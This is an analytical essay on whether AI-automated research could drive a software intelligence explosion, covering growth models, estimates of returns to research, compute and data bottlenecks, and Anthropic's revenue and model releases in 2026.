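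METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's progress would slow without AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, removing the AI would bring the pace down to about 1.2 times the old one, a loss of nearly 40 per cent. On Cotra's scale, AI research reaches parity when losing the people would slow progress less than losing the AI. To reach parity, Anthropic's AI would therefore have to sustain more than 60 per cent of the current pace by itself. That seems unlikely for systems that can't yet contribute much on their own to the most important parts of training.

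Adequacy, the point at which AI alone would still make *some* progress, may be much closer. An AI that does a quarter of a company's research work with only high-level supervision could probably keep making progress for a while towards goals it already had. It is less clear whether it could choose good new goals.

A company could test how much its AI research still needs people by withdrawing them from some projects while leaving the chips, data and permissions in place. Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same tasks, which is a good starting point, but testing dependence on people requires long, open-ended projects. The company could choose thirty projects of similar difficulty, each meant to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and randomly assign each to AI alone, people alone or a mixed team. Every project would get the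 same compute budget and run for six months.

The AI-only projects would start with a broad goal and a copy of the company's code from the first day. After that, nobody would suggest ideas, fix faults or stop a failing experiment except in an emergency, and any such intervention would count as help. The agents couldn't see new results from the other projects, because they could use those results to borrow human judgement. At the end, reviewers who didn't know which team had produced which method would test all the methods in larger training runs.

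| Result of the AI-only projects | Stage for this kind of research |
|---|---|
| No progress | Below adequacy |
| Some progress, but less than people alone | Adequacy |
| More progress than people alone | Parity |
| More than 75% of the mixed teams' progress | Cotra's full automation |
| More progress than the mixed teams | Supremacy |

The people-only projects would be the hardest to staff, because many developers now refuse to work without AI. The company could leave those projects out and still test for adequacy, full automation and supremacy. It would need to run the test at full length, because agents with a good goal and a well-organised codebase could stay productive for weeks after the last human decision. The test becomes informative when the original plan fails and the agents have to choose another.

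## Whether software progress can feed itself on fixed compute

Suppose a company has handed all its research to AI and stopped buying chips, so its AI can improve only through software. Progress then speeds up if the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it doesn't.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

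dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is the quality of the software. If *A* doubles, the company can do the same work with half the compute.
- dA/dt is how much *A* rises per unit of time.
- *E* is effective research labour, which is the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how good they are.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies progress by 2^λ. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
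- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. But if an automated company's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *E* then equals *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the equation becomes:

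growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, continues at the same pace if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the "returns to research effort", or *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

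If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then λ − β is −0.2, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

| | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |

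After 17 months, the software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start in the first column, 14 times in the second, and about nine times in the third. A fading feedback loop therefore looks much like a steady one for the first year or so.

The 17-month estimate depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. Halving both leaves *r* at 1.39 but halves the difference between them, so a tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months. The λ of 1.40 used in the estimate is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. The data can't determine λ and β individually, so the example is better evidence that acceleration is possible than of how long it would take.

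### More researchers or better ones

The equation *E* = *kA* is exact if every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI. If the improvements make AI more capable instead, the equation depends on Chan and colleagues' questionable assumption that better researchers are equivalent to more researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability gains and efficiency gains separately. Capability gains raise the limit on how much research the AI could do, but only efficiency gains supply the labour needed to reach that limit. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth, let alone accelerating growth.

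That result assumes that ability cannot substitute for the number of researchers, which may be wrong for some research. Ord points out that a model in which AI only comes to need less compute to run describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

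### Estimating *r* from past research

When a field progresses at a steady pace, E^λ / A^β stays constant, so the growth of *E* times λ must equal the growth of *A* times β. It follows that

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

*r* is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, one interval ran from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71, so both included 1.

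They also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field grew about threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Effort therefore grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts *r* just below 1.

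There are several reasons to think that the paper-based estimates are too high:

- Software and compute grew together, and some software improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and rather little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. With compute fixed, some of this progress wouldn't have happened.
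- The equation comes from economies where inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

Other reasons suggest that *r* could be higher:

- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training and better tools for the finished model.
- Companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting universities would lower the growth of effort and so raise *r*.
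- AI researchers might find ways to get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

Both methods also assume that software progress has been steady, but it may not have been. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate to work with, and they note that reasoning models may have accelerated progress.

I would therefore not read much into the language-model interval lying entirely above 1. The interval reflects uncertainty within the model, but I have more doubt about whether the model describes a company with a fixed stock of chips.

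### When experiments need chips

Ho and Whitfill's estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips for experiments every year, whereas in an explosion on fixed compute only labour grows. They calculate that if labour accounts for a third of research effort, *r* must be divided by three. That brings all their central estimates below 1.

The cut could be larger or smaller, depending on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

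F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is total research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form on which Ho and Whitfill's cut is based.

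The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two have equal weight and λ is 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar ceiling for the second row, of about 30, which software progress could not exceed even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Once research effort is near its ceiling, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A σ below 1 therefore rules out an acceleration that feeds itself indefinitely, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Even with σ below 1, a company could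 still progress many times faster than today for some time.

### Two answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data covered various years between 2014 and 2024 and included staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips, and the compute used in training. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more chips per researcher. This increase is larger if chips can replace researchers more easily, so its size can be used to estimate σ.

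Their baseline version uses raw compute as the input. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

The other version assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current models. It therefore uses the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a leading training run. As leading models grew, each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a larger share of their money on them, as a company does when it can't do without something. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without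 extra experiments.

The baseline version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess many of the wages. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third as large as training compute at every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The result does show that what matters most is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, a fixed stock of chips allows a great many experiments, but otherwise a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

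### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. In the September 2026 version of their paper, they multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, which is how much algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of extra research effort;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

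If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without growth in staff or compute. The first of the three quantities is *r*. Under full automation with *E* = *kA*, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 1 per cent to research effort, so the other two quantities multiply to 1, and *r* must again exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

The calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of effective compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

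The actual figure seems to be lower, at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points, compounded.

Because of this shortfall, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is too weak to sustain itself for now, though their model doesn't rule out reaching the threshold soon. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may be worth considerably more than the first.

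The fourfold gain is probably too high, as they say. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift implied that research had become about 1.8 times as fast with compute held fixed. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of less than 4 per cent per point, so the loop would have to be about four times stronger to reach the threshold. But the threshold is uncertain too. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models in place of 1, the loop would need only about 8 per cent per point, and the 9 per cent implied by the fourfold gain would be enough. So we can't tell from the calibration whether the loop needs to be four times stronger or has just passed the threshold.

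The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs. Some of the easier targets also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

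### Why the curve doesn't become vertical

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and the graph of *A* would rise towards a vertical line. Ord calls this singular growth and examines what it requires. He also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. In the example, his *r* and the ratio λ/β are both 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

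The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Each round adds a finite amount to *A* and takes some time, called the generation time. For *A* to reach infinity by a fixed date, the company would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then.

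Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite in a finite time, exactly when the improvements add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the generations together take twelve months. If the generations instead take six months, then three, two, one and a half, and so on (six divided by the number of the generation), the total time grows without limit, so growth isn't singular however large the improvements are.

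He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, because training and testing take some minimum time. He expects a sequence more like this:

1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
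4. The software approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

Rounds of fixed length still allow extremely fast growth. If *A* starts at 2 and each three-month round adds the square of *A*'s current value, *A* reaches 6, then 42, then 1,806 after nine months. Ord's result also makes forecasting harder, since growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would fit singular growth and a curve that never becomes vertical equally well.

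### How many researchers can work at once?

A million AI researchers could also run into the limits of working in parallel. In the growth equation, doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

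Trammell adds a quantity that he calls parallelisation technology, which covers whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort is then limited by the scarcer of two things: the researchers themselves and the technology for using them together. What happens after full automation depends on how fast that technology improves:

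- If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual condition on *r* still decides the outcome.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the software as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

This means that an *r* above 1 in past research no longer shows that progress on fixed inputs will explode, though an *r* below 1 still means that it won't.

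Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion. Automated researchers can share code and results instantly and need no training to join a project, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain in how many can work together. Also, the limit applies to adding more copies, the source of progress in most models, but not to making each researcher smarter.

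### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put many of these uncertainties into one simulation for the research organisation Forethought. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check it. The simulation draws three quantities at random from wide ranges:

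- **The initial speed-up.** Automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research.** *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and *r* falls towards zero on the way there.

Davidson and Houlden give their results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace. They assume software supplied half of that progress, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

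| Progress | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

They think making thirty years of progress in one year would take a fundamentally new approach to AI. They also call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

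The median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute, so it is more optimistic than it looks. The same kind of deduction lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also adjust for AI researchers becoming smarter, and much of the disagreement about acceleration is over how large that adjustment should be. The simulation sets σ at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If experiments and labour are much stronger complements than σ = 1 implies, both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration would be smaller.

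The value of *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but even when *r* is below 1, the initial speed-up may greatly affect how much progress happens in the first year. If automation first makes progress eight times as fast in the slowing case from the first table, where λ − β is −0.2, the first doubling takes about 17 days and each later one takes 15 per cent longer. Software still doubles about ten times in the first year, compared with fewer than three times at the old pace, which amounts to nearly four years of software progress in one year.

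### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Statistics on past research can't separate the effects of software, staff and compute, because all three grew together. Experiments can vary them one at a time. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones, and how much past software progress came from better data. One reader of their post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples. Such studies would help show when full automation will arrive, but not whether progress accelerates afterwards.

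Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

A company could combine these proposals by varying the number of agents and their experiment compute independently. The range of agent numbers has to be wide because, with ten times the labour on fixed compute, the values of σ in the earlier table give speed-ups between 2.4 and 4.3, which would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment. With a thousand times the labour, the speed-ups range from about 5 to 266. If progress levelled off, adding compute while keeping the number of agents the same would show whether a shortage of experiments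 was the cause. If the extra compute didn't help, the agents had probably reached the limits of working in parallel.

The company would then have to test the best discoveries in training runs of increasing size, up to its largest. Discoveries that stopped working at larger scales would support Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour can't replace large experiments. Only a few companies have enough compute for this expensive last step.

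Evidence that is easier to gather would help in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, along with how fast their algorithms improve. Ord wants companies to report generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling while the AI kept improving, progress would be approaching the steady exponential growth that he expects after the acceleration.

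## Whether growth needs customers, revenue and outside data

If software progress can keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, an AI company could stop selling its models and use all its computers for research. At present, though, the leading companies buy more chips every year, partly with money from customers.

Releasing a model can improve its successors in two ways. Revenue from customers pays for compute, data and researchers. The company also learns how the model handles real work in places like law offices and hospitals, which its own staff can't easily reproduce. Internal deployment brings in no revenue and teaches the company mostly about its own kind of work. How much release matters for capability takeoff depends on how long a company can fund itself without customers, and on whether AI research requires skills that a model can't learn inside the company.

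### How revenue turns into capability

Cunningham and colleagues include an economic feedback loop in their model of AI progress. Better AI earns more revenue, which its developer spends on compute and data, and these make the next AI better. More training compute or data makes AI more capable even if nobody finds a better algorithm. More compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up the search for better algorithms.

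In their model, the economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. By their central estimates, the software loop has at most about 60 per cent of the strength it would need to do so by itself. They don't estimate how much revenue adds, but we can make a rough guess from Anthropic's accounts.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
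|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Almost $10 billion | About $1.70 |

The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the April to June figures come from Forlini. The January to March figures are the first half of 2026 minus the second quarter. For the latest quarter, the revenue comes from Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026), and the compute bill from Josh You.

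In early 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered only half its compute bill. By early 2026 it covered the whole bill, including research compute. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving nearly $14 billion of revenue for everything else. Kahn puts research compute alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than the $8.9 billion EconoTimes gives for all compute and infrastructure. The two figures must be calculated differently, but the revenue left after serving customers exceeded both.

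Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on new training compute. If its revenue more than doubles whenever its compute doubles, it can afford each doubling sooner than the last, so growth accelerates even without better algorithms. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about what 3.6 doublings of effective compute would normally bring. Over roughly the same period, the company's half-yearly revenue rose 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings. On these numbers, this economic loop is about strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

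The real figure is probably lower, because better models were not the only reason revenue grew. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and that Anthropic's growth might slow once it could no longer take market share. Some businesses would also have started buying AI even if the models had stopped improving. And spending revenue takes longer to have an effect than improving software, since data centres have to be built before a company can use them.

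### How long could a company do without customers?

Investors can fund AI companies in place of customers for a while. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that funding for AI companies' budgets depends largely on investors' expectations.

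Anthropic could keep buying compute for some time without customers. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That would pay for more than three years of compute at $10 billion a quarter. If the compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last a little over a year, or less after paying staff.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software improvements alone have about a 60 per cent chance of producing at least three years' worth of AI progress within a year of full automation, without any new chips. If takeoff is that fast, a company that had already automated its research could stop serving customers and fund the rest of takeoff from its savings. If takeoff takes five years and needs several times as much compute each year, the company will need revenue or new investors.

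Investors also lend because they expect customers to pay eventually. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because institutions will lend against an AI company's long-term payment commitments, at least when an established supplier such as Broadcom or Google takes on part of the risk. A company that stopped selling its product would have more trouble making those commitments.

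In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, and said it expected about half to come due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At October's rate of $81 billion a year, its revenue would total about $340 billion by then, compared with $451.6 billion in commitments. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. The company says it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

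### What a laboratory can teach its own models

A company can generate unlimited practice in skills where a program can check the result. It can have an AI write a million mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass the check, and train the next model on them. Games work the same way because the rules determine who won. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

Other skills get their feedback from the world, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous to consult.

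| Skill | What shows whether it worked | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | Seconds or minutes |
| Fixing a software fault | Automatic tests | Minutes or hours |
| Choosing a research direction | Experiments and later training runs | Weeks or months |
| Finding a drug that slows ageing | The health of people who take it | Decades |
| Running a company well | Its results over many years | Years or decades |

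The wait matters most when a model needs many attempts to learn a skill. Suppose it needs 10,000. If a program can check each attempt in a minute and the company can run 1,000 at once, the model finishes in ten minutes. If each attempt takes six months and the company can afford only 100 at once, the model needs 50 years. A model that could learn the same skill from 100 attempts would need only six months.

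The dispute about data is therefore largely about how many examples future models will need. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson argues that automated researchers will probably find a much more efficient learning method quickly. Human learning shows that such a method is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its self-driving cars. An AI that quickly learned many different digital jobs would probably have a general method of learning, and might then need only a small sample of real-world tasks to confirm that the method worked there too.

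Sceptics doubt that a method developed in simulations would transfer so well. They also argue that relying on artificial data is circular, because current models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate them accurately and won't understand them without data from real ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of examples from human experts in every field.

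Human learning is good evidence that AI could learn from far less data, but it doesn't show that automated researchers would find out how within months. A company might need several new ideas and have to test each one in large models.

### Buying experience from experts

A company that lacks data from customers can buy some of it. Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Part of the demand is for training environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act, see the consequences and earn a reward for doing well. An environment for accountancy might contain a fictional company's books, accounting software and a way to grade the finished accounts.

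Companies also make data themselves. By some guesses, this uses around 20 per cent of their compute, which would be worth billions more at each company. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, so the size of the market is uncertain.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work, and he warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". One of his company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Recording experts at work doesn't solve the problem, because the recordings are usually too unstructured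 for current training methods.

McIntyre sells this expertise, so he has some interest in its scarcity. He accepts that the limits could change. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design environments. If it can, companies will need fewer experts for each environment, though they may still need people to judge whether the grading rewards good work.

This market weakens the case that growth needs customers, because an AI company can pay a lawyer to write and grade legal tasks without selling anything to law firms. But the company still depends on people outside it and needs the money to pay them.

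### Will a shortage of data slow AI research itself?

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, expects the need for data to delay an intelligence explosion by several years. He told the publication Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done.

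Reed imagines that every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera, describes the job aloud and answers the AI's questions. He thinks that even then the company would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt at training would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data.

His argument is stronger for making chips than for improving software. An AI developer doesn't have TSMC's knowledge, but it already employs experts in its own research and has their code, their failed experiments and their discussions of what to try next. When AI agents run the experiments, the company can record every step and result, so internal deployment supplies the kind of experience that matters most for software research.

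A company can run many small experiments but only a few large training runs, so its models get little practice in predicting which ideas will work at full scale. Reed also doubts that even a very good automated researcher would be good at inventing a new approach to AI. Having customers wouldn't solve either problem, because customers can't tell a company which training method to use.

### Research skill can run ahead of other skills

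Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which determine how useful AI is to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the software loop to work. An AI could get much better at training models and still be mediocre at negotiating contracts or managing a hospital.

Broad capabilities would accelerate too if better algorithms kept improving them at a steady rate, but the gains may shrink. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes a model 10 per cent better at negotiating, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The model would never become more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Algorithms could then improve explosively while negotiation barely changed, perhaps because there were no more useful examples of it to train on.

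Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. They expect it mainly where results are easy to check, including software and mathematics, and expect slow progress in messier fields. Capability takeoff would then be hard to describe with a single date, because an AI might be far beyond human level at writing efficient code several years before it could run a business.

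The gap could also close suddenly. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from few examples or keep learning while it works. Either discovery could turn its narrow advantage into a broad one, roughly as Davidson expects. Alternatively, research may need more breadth than the model's sharp division implies. If the best new ideas depend on judgement that agents don't learn from benchmarks, narrow progress will slow as well.

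Narrow skills can also earn a lot of money. Programming speeds up AI research and is one of the main things businesses buy from Anthropic. The same model can therefore help a company's researchers and bring in revenue, at least while so many customers want software.

### Are the frictions structural?

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of fast takeoff, argues that people too readily assume a clever enough AI could do without deployment. It accepts that AI will shorten the time each model improvement takes, but says companies must eventually justify the cost of training, learn what their models do badly in real settings, and collect data that makes the models worth paying for. The essay calls these bottlenecks "structural, not incidental", meaning that better AI doesn't remove them.

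On the financial risk, the essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he couldn't buy a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027, even though part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold. If he bought that much and revenue grew only fivefold, or the growth came a year late, he said the company would go bankrupt. So a company that believes in fast takeoff may still have to plan its purchases around what customers will probably pay.

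The essay then considers an economy in which AI agents trade mainly with one another. In its example, a person asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One agent runs the research and pays a second to build a data centre. The second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth for a power plant. Almost none of this activity waits for a human customer. But the work began with a human goal, and the agents still have to deal with biology, property law and people's judgements about acceptable risk.

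One reader replied that researchers who expect a fast takeoff have considered the frictions. Forethought and the AI Futures Project have tried to measure diminishing returns and shortages of compute, and would probably argue that the returns to research are high enough to overcome them. The reader thought this was very uncertain. The author answered that he gave bottlenecks more weight but had no better model, and that his essay was mostly about broad economic change.

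That reply narrows the essay's conclusion considerably, since slow adoption mainly delays impact takeoff. Capability growth needs money and data, but companies can get some of both without broad deployment. Another reader added that successes make investors more willing to fund the next attempt, so a company that keeps delivering better models can survive losses for longer. The essay is right that somebody has to pay, but it doesn't show that companies must recoup their spending before takeoff is over.

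### Claude Mythos and the two-month gap

Anthropic held a strong model back from general use in 2026. The dates and access rules below come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, both from June 2026, and from Anthropic's account of its engineers' work.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April release | Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview internally | Anthropic staff |
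| April | Anthropic announces the model but restricts it because of its hacking ability | Staff, and selected organisations securing their software through Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | The public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model |

While Anthropic kept its best model off the market for about two months, its annualized revenue rose from $30 billion early in the second quarter to $47 billion by late May, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. This shows that a company can hold back its best model for that long and still increase its revenue by more than half, because customers will pay for its weaker models.

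The gap also gave Anthropic's researchers an advantage over outsiders. Todd reports that in an internal survey of 18 of them, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. None had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two months earlier.

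The episode is much weaker evidence that AI companies don't need customers at all. Anthropic was still selling other models, and organisations outside the company were using Mythos. Two months is also too short to show whether a lack of outside data would hold back later models. Much of Mythos's ability may also have come from spending more money. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as some evidence that it was about five times as large. He thinks an unusually big increase in training compute is one of the likelier explanations for its lead.

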